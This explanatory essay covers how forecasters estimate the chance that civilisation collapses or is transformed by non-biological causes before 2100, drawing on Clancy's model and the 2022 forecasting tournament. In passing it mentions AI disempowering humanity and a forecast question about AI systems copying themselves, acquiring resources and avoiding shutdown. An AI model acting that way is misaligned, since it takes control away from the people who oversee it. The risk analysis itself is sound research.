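# Estimating the chance that civilisation collapses or is transformed by non-biological causes before 2100

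## What is being estimated and why

Forecasters of civilisational risk estimate the chance that something will end or transform industrial civilisation within a stated period, usually by 2100. There is no record of past cases, so researchers survey specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or disease, and generalists with a good record on shorter-range questions. Part of the total is also useful outside the field. Forecasts about engineered pandemics (outbreaks of pathogens that people have deliberately modified) are hard to interpret without the chance that civilisation collapses, dies out or changes beyond recognition for reasons unconnected with disease.

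Suppose two forecasters each give a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100. The first expects the world to carry on much as it is and thinks such pandemics are rare. The second sees a 60% chance that nuclear war or AI remakes the world before such a pandemic can happen, and a 25% chance of a pandemic in the remaining 40% of cases, which also gives 10% overall. Their forecasts match, but they disagree by a factor of two and a half about the danger in a world that stays roughly as it is, which is the world that most pandemic planning has to address.

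Both have given an *unconditional* forecast: the chance of the event, whatever else happens. The 25% is a *conditional* probability, the chance of the event on the assumption that something else holds. A standard identity links them:

Pr(pandemic) = Pr(pandemic | world carries on) × Pr(world carries on) + Pr(pandemic | world does not) × Pr(world does not)

If the last product is zero, the conditional forecast equals the unconditional forecast divided by the chance that the world carries on. But the product may not be zero, because a nuclear war in 2095, for example, would leave most of the century for a pandemic to strike first.

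Some published estimates also contain an unstated condition. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 claims about the probability of existential hazards. They generally treat risk assessments as assuming "business as usual", meaning that people keep working about as hard to reduce risk as they did when the assessor made the estimate. Anyone who adjusts such an estimate for the chance of upheaval may therefore be correcting it twice.

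### Two ways for the current regime to end

The vocabulary for this problem comes from the economist Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) uses the term "current epistemic regime", or *current regime* for short, for a world enough like the recent past that historical trends can guide forecasts. An *exit* is the end of that regime, through collapse, extinction or transformation. Clancy's examples are explosive growth driven by AI, the extinction or disempowerment of humanity by AI whose goals conflict with ours, nuclear war, and a climate tipping point. *Matt Clancy on whether science is good*, an 80,000 Hours interview from the same month, adds supervolcanoes, meteorites and a world run by authorities whose values we would reject.

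Clancy wants to know how long one can keep extrapolating the last century's steady gains in income and life expectancy. The estimate therefore combines nuclear war with an economic miracle, since the extrapolation fails in both cases. The grouping also suits pandemic forecasters, because today's estimates of pandemic risk describe neither a world in ruins nor a world of superabundant machine labour. It would be wrong for most other purposes, such as deciding which outcomes to prevent.

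The quantity to estimate is the chance of a *non-biological exit*, meaning an end to the current regime that is not caused by a natural or engineered pandemic. A pandemic could also end the regime, but the correction is meant to recover pandemic risk, so it must exclude that risk.

Most of the chance of collapse or transformation must come from human activity. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review, cites an estimate that the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and eruptions is below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. That comes to less than 1 in 10,000 over the rest of the century. The review cautions that this estimate doesn't account for how fragile modern civilisation may be, and that a shock can cause a civilisation to collapse without wiping out the species. There is no comparable historical record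 for advanced AI or nuclear war between great powers, so the overall estimate relies heavily on surveys. The resulting probabilities are degrees of belief, not observed frequencies.

For the transformation route, *transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters need something they can check, so they usually use world economic growth above 15% in a single year as a stand-in. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in just over two decades; at 15% it would double in five years. Clancy thinks such growth is probably necessary for transformative AI but not sufficient, because a burst of a few years might be followed by a plateau.

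Transformative AI also differs from *AGI*, meaning AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all non-physical work. Someone can expect AGI but doubt that transformative AI will follow soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project with 22 participants, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, with a median of 88% among the worried and 90% among the sceptics. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. A forecast of AGI is therefore a poor substitute for a forecast of an exit, at least for people who think as the sceptics do.

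### From mass death to extinction

Collapse is harder to define than growth, and most survey questions are about deaths instead. The main example is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and *superforecasters* (generalists with a proven record on short-range questions) spent months there debating long-range threats.

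The tournament defined *catastrophe* as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would be some 800 million people. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the results, finds it unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify, because the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over decades. Other writers use much lower thresholds. One definition that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites starts at 10 million deaths, so two estimates of "global catastrophe" can differ hugely even if the forecasters agree about what is likely to happen.

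The 10% bar is high, but a catastrophe that meets it might still leave the current regime in place. A world that had lost a tenth of its people could still have power grids, universities and most of its governments, and Clancy suspects that it would return to its old path.

*Collapse* is the lasting loss of the institutions and technology of industrial civilisation, without extinction. The loss need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reserves its own category for irreversible collapse, in which people permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. That criterion is sensible if the concern is humanity's long-run future, but it is too strict here. A dark age of two hundred years followed by full recovery would not meet it, but would still be an exit, since no trend from the twentieth century would have survived.

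In the tournament, *extinction* meant the human population falling below 5,000. This is far more severe than collapse, and nuclear war is the clearest example of the difference. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review cites modelling in which a war between the United States and Russia could kill over 5 billion people, though another modelling team predicts less soot and a milder outcome. Even given the higher death toll, ÓhÉigeartaigh still judges nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly. An estimate of collapse based only on answers about extinction would therefore leave out nearly all of the risk from nuclear war.

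The last term, *existential catastrophe*, is not simply a more severe outcome than the others. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in using it for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and anything else equally permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki include permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses for good any real influence over where civilisation goes but may remain alive and prosperous. So an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. Popular estimates of AI "doom" often mix these meanings, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that many experts also give no date, which makes their numbers nearly impossible to compare.

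With no direct question about collapse, the best one can do is trap it between two answers:

Pr(extinction) ≤ Pr(collapse or extinction) ≤ Pr(catastrophe)

Clancy uses both ends this way, after removing the biological share from each. The lower bound is safe, but the upper bound depends on the assumption that any collapse would kill a tenth of humanity within five years. That seems right for a nuclear war but less obviously so for a decline spread over two generations. Neither bound covers a bloodless takeover by AI, though the growth question might if the AI made the economy more productive.

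The 2023 project included a question on collapse, but its narrow definition limits its usefulness here. Matthews (2024) explained in Vox that "unrecoverable collapse" meant a population below 1 million, or a world economy below $1 trillion, for a million years or more. That is very nearly extinction. An economy reduced to a tenth of its present size for three centuries would not count, although it would plainly be an exit.

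### Yearly hazards and medians

Survey answers usually arrive as cumulative probabilities: the chance P that something happens at some point in the next n years. Models such as Clancy's need a *yearly hazard*, the chance that it happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Call this h and suppose that it never changes. Getting through n years without the event means getting through each one, so (1 − h)ⁿ = 1 − P, and therefore

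h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A 20% chance over ten years corresponds to a yearly hazard of 1 − 0.8^(1/10), or about 2.2%. Dividing 20% by ten gives 2%, which is slightly too low, because a yearly hazard of 2% produces only an 18.3% chance over ten years. The error becomes serious when P is large. For a 90% chance over ten years, division gives 9% a year, while the formula gives 20.6%.

Clancy assumes a constant hazard for convenience, and concedes that it probably does not match what the forecasters believed. Someone who expects transformative AI in the 2030s or not at all expects the hazard to rise and then fall. Spreading that person's estimate evenly to 2100 understates the risk over the next fifteen years and overstates it in the 2080s.

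The P in the formula is nearly always a *median* forecast, the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from lowest to highest. If five people say 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 60%, the median is 2%, while the average is 13.6%. The median keeps one extreme answer from dominating, but it also hides the fact that one person in five put the chance at 60%, which matters if that person might be right.

Medians also do not add up. If three forecasters give collapse 1%, 5% and 20%, and give transformation, in the same order, 30%, 2% and 3%, the medians are 5% and 3%, which sum to 8%. But the forecasters' own totals are 31%, 7% and 23%, with a median of 23%. Clancy's estimate of the chance of an exit adds one group's median for disaster to its median for transformation, so it can differ from the typical member's estimate for exits as a whole.

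### Clancy's question

Clancy set out to determine whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the harm from added *biorisk* (the risk of mass death from natural or engineered pathogens), not to estimate the chance of an exit. To do this, Clancy imagines pausing all science for one year. Discoveries take a couple of decades to become technology, so after that delay people would be a little poorer and less healthy than without the pause. In exchange, the world would get one more year before what Clancy calls the "time of perils", when small groups become able to engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones.

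Because the benefits lie so far off, it matters whether the current regime will still be there to receive them. Let p be the chance that it lasts another year. The chance that it is still in place after t years is then pᵗ, and Clancy writes the expected welfare of year t as

pᵗ × n(t)u(t) + (1 − pᵗ) × n̂(t)û(t)

where n is the number of people alive and u their average welfare, and the hats mark the same quantities after an exit. Nobody knows what to put in for the quantities with hats. Clancy's way round this is to assume that pausing science changes neither the chance of an exit nor what life is like afterwards. The second term is then identical with and without the pause, and it disappears when one subtracts the first scenario from the second. What remains is the effect of science inside the current regime, weighted by pᵗ.

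That weight behaves exactly like an economist's discount rate, but for a different reason. Clancy gives people in 2150 the same moral importance as people now and discounts their welfare only because the effect of today's policies on them is so hard to know. Clancy settles on an exit chance of 2% a year, at which a benefit twenty years away keeps about two thirds of its weight and one a century away keeps 13%. The cancellation works only if science doesn't affect the chance of an exit. It fails if faster science might lead to a virus capable of ending civilisation, and Clancy drops the assumption when analysing that case.

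The chance of an exit thus enters the calculation twice, as the discount and as the correction to the pandemic forecasts, and Clancy uses a different value for each. A higher chance of exit shrinks the benefits of science more than its dangers, because the dangers arrive first. It also raises the pandemic risk inferred for a world where no exit happens. Both effects strengthen the case for slowing down, so an error in the chance of exit would not cancel out.

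## The 2022 tournament on catastrophe, extinction and explosive growth

Clancy's estimate of the chance of an exit starts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, some on AI, nuclear weapons or disease and others on existential risk in general. The institute wanted to know whether people with very different credentials would agree about humanity's prospects after debating them, and they did not. Clancy nonetheless calls the results the gold standard for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who would start from other numbers.

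The superforecasters had either earned that label in a 2015 study or done very well in later tournaments run by the company Good Judgment. The organisers recruited the experts through advertisements, university departments and organisations that work on existential risk. Williams (2023), in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, warns against treating the 14 biorisk experts as representative of their field; eight of them were graduate students. A reader's comment under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the institute's summary of the results, quotes two figures from the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned about human extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect who volunteers for such a tournament rather than expertise.

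### Stages and prizes

Participants first worked alone, forecasting on questions from a list of 59. They then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate and revision. Finally, everyone saw the other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the whole process.

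Paying people for accuracy is difficult when the question concerns 2100. A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. The XPT offered accuracy prizes only for questions about 2024 and 2030, plus prizes for well-argued written rationales. For later dates it used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The closest predictions earned the reward.

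Reciprocal scoring rests on the hope that people who understand a debate well enough to predict everyone's answers also tend to be right. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI risk?* (Hadshar, 2023) cites evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether that holds over decades. The method also rewards people for predicting the crowd's mistake when the whole crowd shares one.

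The participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole. The top fifth was only five people, so this is not a good reason to favour low estimates. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Many of them had spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so their higher scores may reflect familiarity more than insight.

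### The forecasts by cause

The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median domain expert gave 20% and 6%. AI accounts for much of the difference. AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%, and superforecasters put it at about 2%. The table gives the superforecasters' medians for both outcomes and the experts' medians for extinction. Each specialist panel answered for its own field.

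| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.01% (both kinds of pathogen) |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | (in the row above) |
| Non-anthropogenic | 0.05% | 0.0043% | – |
| All causes, as a separate question | 9.05% | 1% | 6% |

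*Non-anthropogenic* means natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes. The question excluded natural diseases, as *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* points out, so the table does not count them twice.

Superforecasters consider nuclear war the most likely cause of catastrophe but AI the most likely cause of extinction, five times as likely as the next cause. They evidently think that nuclear war would leave many survivors. Pathogens make up less than a quarter of their catastrophe figures, so they see most of the danger of mass death as non-biological.

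The pathogen rows are weaker evidence than the others. The institute's funders worried that a detailed discussion of how to kill a tenth of humanity with a virus might help someone do it (an *information hazard*). The organisers therefore asked those questions only in surveys before and after the main tournament, with no written arguments. Only 73 superforecasters and 7 biorisk experts completed the later survey.

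The main tournament did include pandemics with a lower death toll, defined as more than 1% of humanity within five years. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance of an engineered pandemic on that scale by 2100 and a 3.62% chance of a natural one. Experts gave 10.25% and 8.14%. Comparing the 4% with the 0.8% in the table suggests that superforecasters expect about one in five of these engineered pandemics to kill a tenth of humanity, though the two estimates came from different surveys.

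The tournament had no question about collapse, but one question came close. It concerned a fall of at least 70% in world production of the main crops within three years. In a companion post on the tournament's broader questions, Williams reports that both superforecasters and experts put the chance of this at about 6% by 2100, and that most teams thought nuclear war was the most likely cause. Industrial civilisation seems unlikely to get through such a famine intact. The two groups were far apart on total catastrophe, so their agreement here suggests that they share much the same view of the older routes to collapse and differ mainly over AI.

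The 6% fits poorly with the superforecasters' 4% for a nuclear catastrophe, since a crop failure that severe would very probably kill more than a tenth of humanity. Other causes could explain the difference, and some forecasters cited climate change, AI and disease. But those causes would have to account for about a third of the risk, although most teams were thinking mainly of nuclear war.

### Do the parts add up to the whole?

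The superforecasters' medians for the separate causes of catastrophe sum to 7.98%, about one percentage point less than their 9.05% total. A consistent person's total must be at least the largest single risk and at most the sum of all the risks, which counts a century with two catastrophes twice. One person could therefore give these answers consistently only if they believed in some further cause, such as climate change or a conventional world war, neither of which has a row in the table.

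But the shortfall could also come from the use of medians, which need not add up. The mismatch can be large when forecasters worry about different causes. Suppose three forecasters each give 10% to one cause and 1% to each of the other two, with the first most worried about AI, the second about nuclear war and the third about pandemics. The median for each cause is 1%, so the medians sum to 3%, but each forecaster's total is about 12%.

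In the opposite case, the same person gives the median estimate on every question, and the group's medians add up exactly. The XPT was closer to this case, because participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. That may be why the gap for catastrophe is so small.

The match is much worse for extinction, where the superforecasters' medians for separate causes sum to 0.47%, less than half their total of 1%. Individual answers differed by factors of hundreds or more, so the medians can diverge more. People may also have picked 1% for the total because it is a round number. If an analyst subtracts the biological share from the total, the result still includes about half a percentage point that the superforecasters did not assign to any particular cause.

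The experts' medians for extinction by AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens sum to 4.56%, compared with a total of 6%. An additional reason for a mismatch here is that the parts come from separate panels of 29 AI experts, 14 nuclear experts and 7 biorisk experts, while the total comes from all the domain experts together. The sum combines each panel's view of its own field, which need not match what any expert believes overall.

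These sample sizes also limit how precisely the medians represent each group. For total extinction risk by 2100, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about twice the lower end for superforecasters and three times the lower end for domain experts. These intervals cover only how much the median might have changed if the institute had recruited different people of the same kind, not how unsure each person was or whether the whole group was wrong.

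### The growth question

The tournament's question about economic transformation was whether global real GDP in any year by 2100 would exceed 115% of "the highest GDP reported in any full prior year". If a war halved the world economy, growth of 20% a year during the recovery would not count, because output would have to exceed its pre-war peak by more than 15%. A yes therefore means transformation rather than recovery, which keeps this route to an exit separate from collapse.

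The median superforecaster gave a 2.75% chance and the median AI expert gave 25%. The AI experts' figure comes from only five people, while the superforecasters' comes from 34 (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The median across all experts was 19%.

The institute asked the question again after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, in a survey without accuracy rewards or discussion:

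| Growth above 15% by 2100 | Tournament | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |
| AI experts | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) |

The superforecasters' answer hardly changed, while the AI experts' answer fell by four fifths. The fall probably happened because the original five experts were unusual, since the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, just as the survey was starting, might have been expected to raise the answer. The five had months of discussion to inform their answers, unlike the 23 in the survey, but an estimate of exit risk that uses the 25% depends on the views of only five people.

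Participants in the same survey also estimated the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as growth above the same 15% threshold. Superforecasters gave 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, and AI experts gave 15% by 2070 but 5% by 2100. Each group's estimates are inconsistent, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

The use of medians can't explain this inconsistency either, though it could for the sums. If every person gives the longer period at least as high a chance as the shorter one, the group's median for the longer period must be at least as high too. So, assuming that the same people answered both questions, some of them contradicted themselves. The phrase "transformative AI" probably made them think of AI breakthroughs, while a question that mentioned only GDP made them think of the history of GDP. For the AI experts, that difference in presentation changed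 the estimate by a factor of three.

Superforecasters doubted explosive growth even though they thought AGI was likely. They gave a 75% chance that by 2100 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a prominent writer on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. Dividing their 2.75% chance of explosive growth by that figure roughly implies a chance below 4% of explosive growth this century if AGI arrives. The five AI experts gave 87% for AGI, and the same calculation gives 29% for them.

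The loose definition, under which Bostrom decides what counts, explains part of the contrast. When the later survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation, superforecasters gave it only a 13% chance by 2070.

### Why debate did not close the gap

After four months of argument, neither group had changed the other's views much. During the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' estimates for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' estimates grew by 35%. The institute asked a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most kept their answers, according to Astral Codex Ten.

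Participants have offered practical explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, thought that the organisers had asked participants to persuade each other on too many questions (59), and noticed nobody with deep expertise in machine learning. Others, commenting on the institute's announcement, complained that they had to argue in written threads with a dozen mostly anonymous people, and that replies could take more than a week. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

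Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for why months of good arguments did not bring the two groups closer together. Instead of weighing all the evidence impartially, people look partly for evidence that confirms what they already think, and they can do so more freely when no result will embarrass them for decades. In line with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range. They also overestimated how worried other people were about AI in the long run. This doesn't show which side was wrong, because a sceptic can cling to a low number just as freely. The institute's later review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, found the two groups about equally accurate on short-range questions, so their record doesn't show which side was wrong either.

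Different expectations about AI progress explain part of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters. Among the people who answered the later survey, the experts had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2% in the tournament, about nine times the superforecasters' 0.225%. When asked in the survey to assume AGI by 2070, the experts gave 6% and the superforecasters 1%, a sixfold difference. When asked to assume economic growth above 15% by 2070, the experts gave 3% and the superforecasters 1%, a threefold difference.

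The institute's 2023 project removed most of the practical obstacles by having 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics work on AI risk alone. All of the worried participants were domain experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents jointly look for the evidence that ought to settle their dispute. The participants searched for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds about the danger by 2100. The study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

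Neither group moved substantially towards the other. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the worried group finished with a median of 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. One of the questions expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

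That is strong evidence against blaming the XPT's result on slow comment threads and overloaded participants. It also means this dispute is unlikely to end soon, since most of it concerns what happens after 2030. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted a lot of evidence before expecting anything else. The worried group gave more weight to arguments about what systems more capable than people would do.

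The two groups were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement is therefore about speed. It is just as important for an estimate that stops at 2100, because a transformation in 2300 would leave the current regime in place for the whole of this century.

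## From tournament answers to a chance of leaving the current regime

Nobody in the 2022 tournament directly forecast the end of the current regime, so Clancy derived its probability in an appendix from forecasts of extinction, biological risk and economic growth. The calculation takes a few lines and requires little judgement beyond the choice of inputs.

### Extinction plus explosive growth

The calculation starts from the chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause, which was 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. To remove the biological part, Clancy reasons that humanity survives only if it escapes both biological and non-biological extinction. If the two are independent, their survival chances multiply:

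Pr(no extinction) = Pr(no biological extinction) × Pr(no non-biological extinction)

Rearranged, this becomes

Pr(non-biological extinction) = 1 − (1 − total) / (1 − biological)

The experts put biological extinction at 1%, so their non-biological figure is 1 − 0.94/0.99, or 5.1%. For superforecasters Clancy gets 0.9%, which equals 1 − 0.99/0.999. Clancy must therefore have used 0.1% for biological extinction, the superforecasters' answer before the tournament. They had lowered it to 0.01% by the end. Using the later answer would give 0.99%, so the mistake makes little difference.

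The other way out of the regime is transformation, for which Clancy uses the chance of world growth above 15% in some year by 2100. Superforecasters gave 2.75% and AI experts 25%. Assuming that extinction and transformation exclude each other, the two chances add up:

- Superforecasters: 0.9% + 2.75% = 3.65%
- Experts: 5.1% + 25% = 30.1%

The tournament ended late in 2022, so Clancy spreads these totals over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100. This gives a constant annual hazard of about 0.05% for superforecasters and 0.46% for experts.

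The experts' view in this calculation combines answers from different groups, so it may not match the view of any actual expert. The 6% comes from all the domain experts, the 1% from the biorisk panel and the 25% from five AI experts. Clancy acknowledges the mismatch but argues that the bias should be limited because experts who worried about one catastrophic risk tended to worry about the others. However, the 25%, which is the answer on growth, makes up five sixths of the total and is the weakest input. Replacing it with the 5% that a larger group of AI experts gave in the later survey lowers the experts' chance of an exit by 2100 from 30% to 10%, or 0.14% a year.

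### Bounds on collapse

Counting only extinction understates the chance that a disaster ends the current regime, since one that knocked humanity "back to the stone age", in Clancy's words, would also end it. Clancy repeats the calculation with catastrophe in place of extinction to see how much difference this could make.

The inputs for superforecasters are now 9.04% for all catastrophes and 0.85% for those from engineered pathogens, trivially different from the figures in the table of causes above. They give 1 − 0.9096/0.9915, or 8.3%. The experts' 20% and 4% give 16.7%. Adding the same growth forecasts as before produces the second and fourth rows here:

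| Group and measure of disaster | Non-biological disaster | Growth above 15% | Exit by 2100 | Exit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.9% | 2.75% | 3.65% | 0.05% |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 8.3% | 2.75% | 11.0% | 0.15% |
| Experts, extinction | 5.1% | 25% | 30.1% | 0.46% |
| Experts, catastrophe | 16.7% | 25% | 41.7% | 0.70% |

A footnote in Clancy's appendix has a misprint in the superforecasters' yearly chance of staying in the regime when disaster is defined as catastrophe. It gives 99.54%, but the footnote's own inputs give 99.85%, as does the appendix's main text. The 99.54% is the experts' result from the extinction version, probably copied by accident. Using it would triple the superforecasters' yearly chance of leaving the regime.

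The chance of collapse should lie between the extinction and catastrophe figures, so each pair of rows gives a lower and upper bound on the chance of an exit. For superforecasters, the upper bound is three times the lower one because most of their exit risk comes from disasters of uncertain severity. For experts, it is only 1.4 times the lower one. Both of the experts' bounds include the same 25%, which makes their range narrow but doesn't show that their estimate is precise.

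Clancy treats the catastrophe version as too high, because losing a tenth of humanity might not end the regime. But the superforecasters' 6% chance of a collapse in world crop production is a reason to favour the upper end of the range. Adding their growth forecast to that 6% gives nearly 9%, although the 6% includes some crop failures caused by disease.

The upper figures are slightly too high for two reasons. First, Clancy removes engineered pandemics but not natural ones. This makes no difference for extinction, but superforecasters gave a 1% chance of a natural pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, and experts gave 1.5%. Removing natural pandemics too lowers the upper figures to about 10% and 40%. Second, the totals include risk that forecasters didn't assign to any particular cause. Adding only the superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons and natural hazards gives 6.2% for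 non-biological catastrophe instead of 8.3%.

The growth question is also an imperfect test, because it would include the brief bursts of growth that worry Clancy and could miss real transformations. An economy growing by 10% a year would double every seven years, and twentieth-century trends would be of little use for predicting it, but it would never meet the 15% threshold.

### The 2% estimate

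Clancy did not use any of these rates to discount the future benefits of science. The four results range from 0.05% to 0.7% a year, and a value near the middle, 0.2%, would give the current regime an even chance of lasting another 350 years. Clancy considers that too stable, because the forecasters answered only for the period to 2100 and their answers may be a poor guide to later centuries, and because the regime might also end in ways other than mass death or explosive growth.

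For comparison, Clancy cites the charity evaluator GiveWell, which discounts future benefits by 1.4% a year for the chance that economic change, catastrophe or political instability prevents them. But this rate probably reflects upheavals where GiveWell's charities work, and those need not be global. It also omits changes that make a policy's benefits unpredictable without destroying them.

Clancy therefore built a second estimate out of three parts:

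| Part | Chance per year | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | 1.6% | A panel's views on AGI by 2043 |
| Extinction from other causes | 0.08% | Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* |
| A major economic break | 0.3% | Thomas Philippon's history of productivity |

The sum is 1.98%, which Clancy rounds to 2%. Over 77 years, a 2% chance each year of leaving the current regime implies a 79% chance of leaving it by 2100. That is nearly double the highest figure from the tournament and more than twenty times the lowest.

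In March 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) invited essays on when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The judges were Open Philanthropy employees from its global health and long-run future teams. To let entrants know what views they had to change, Open Philanthropy (2023) disclosed that the judges' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%.

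A 10% chance spread over twenty years is a yearly hazard of 0.5%, and a 45% chance is one of 2.9%. Clancy's 1.6% corresponds to a 27.5% chance by 2043, halfway between the two ends of the range. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Clancy describes the choice as looking "in the middle". The median judge's estimate could still be far below 27.5%, for example if most judges were close to 10% and one was at 45%. Open Philanthropy kept the panel anonymous and published only the two ends of the range, so outsiders cannot work out the median.

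The panel was also answering a question about AGI, meaning roughly AI that can be quickly and cheaply trained to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at human cost or less. Clancy treats its arrival as an exit from the current regime. This is more reasonable than it would be if the definition didn't require the AI to be cheap, since a machine that costs more than the worker it replaces changes little. Even so, AGI need not bring transformation. If it did so in only 29% of cases, as the answers of the tournament's five AI experts implied, the 1.6% would fall to about 0.5%. Clancy also expressed doubts to 80,000 Hours that AGI would cause explosive growth.

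Assuming the rate holds until 2100 matters as much as setting it at 1.6% a year. The panel's forecasts covered twenty years, and Clancy assumes the same hazard in every later year. Compounded to 2100, this gives a 71% chance of transformative AI, compared with 25% from the tournament's AI experts and 2.75% from its superforecasters. The difference in the chance of transformative AI accounts for almost the whole gap between the two estimates of the chance of leaving the current regime.

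**The extinction part.** Ord's estimates concern existential catastrophe over the century to 2120. Aird (2020), a database of published estimates of existential risk, lists them by cause:

| Cause, by 2120 | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| All causes | 1 in 6 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
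| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Clancy subtracts the 1 in 10 for AI from Ord's total of 1 in 6 and converts the remaining 1 in 15 to 0.08% a year. Half of that 1 in 15 is Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, so the 0.08% still includes biological risk. Clancy also describes Ord's figures as chances of extinction by 2100, but they cover a broader outcome and a longer period. Removing engineered pandemics and spreading the remainder over the full hundred years gives a hazard of about 0.03% a year.

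In the other direction, Ord's definition leaves out any collapse from which humanity eventually recovers. That explains why Ord gives nuclear war only 1 chance in 1,000, while superforecasters gave a 4% chance that it would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. An estimate of the chance of leaving the current regime should count recoverable collapses. None of these corrections changes the 2% much. Ord meant the numbers only "to show the right order of magnitude", in a passage that Aird quotes.

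The last component is economic and comes from work on total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by a steady amount each year, rather than by a steady percentage as economists usually assume, with rare breaks after which the yearly amount is different. Clancy counts one such break in the roughly 300 years since 1700, in the 1930s, and so puts the chance of a break at about 0.3% a year.

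Philippon's summary lists three breaks, in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. Two of them fall after 1700, which would double the rate to about 0.6%. More seriously, a break of this kind is much milder than the other exits. The yearly gain in productivity changed around 1930, but people still caught influenza and built hospitals, and a forecast of pandemic risk made in 1925 would still have been meaningful. The component may belong in a discount on the benefits of science, which depend on growth, but not in an estimate of collapse or transformation.

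It also fits awkwardly with the rest of the model. Clancy assumes that science and technology raise incomes by 1% every year for as long as the regime lasts. If productivity instead rises by a fixed amount each year, its percentage growth must slowly fall towards zero. *Is Growth Additive?*, a more recent paper by Jones, Lopez-Salido and Philippon, again finds strong evidence for the additive pattern in the United States.

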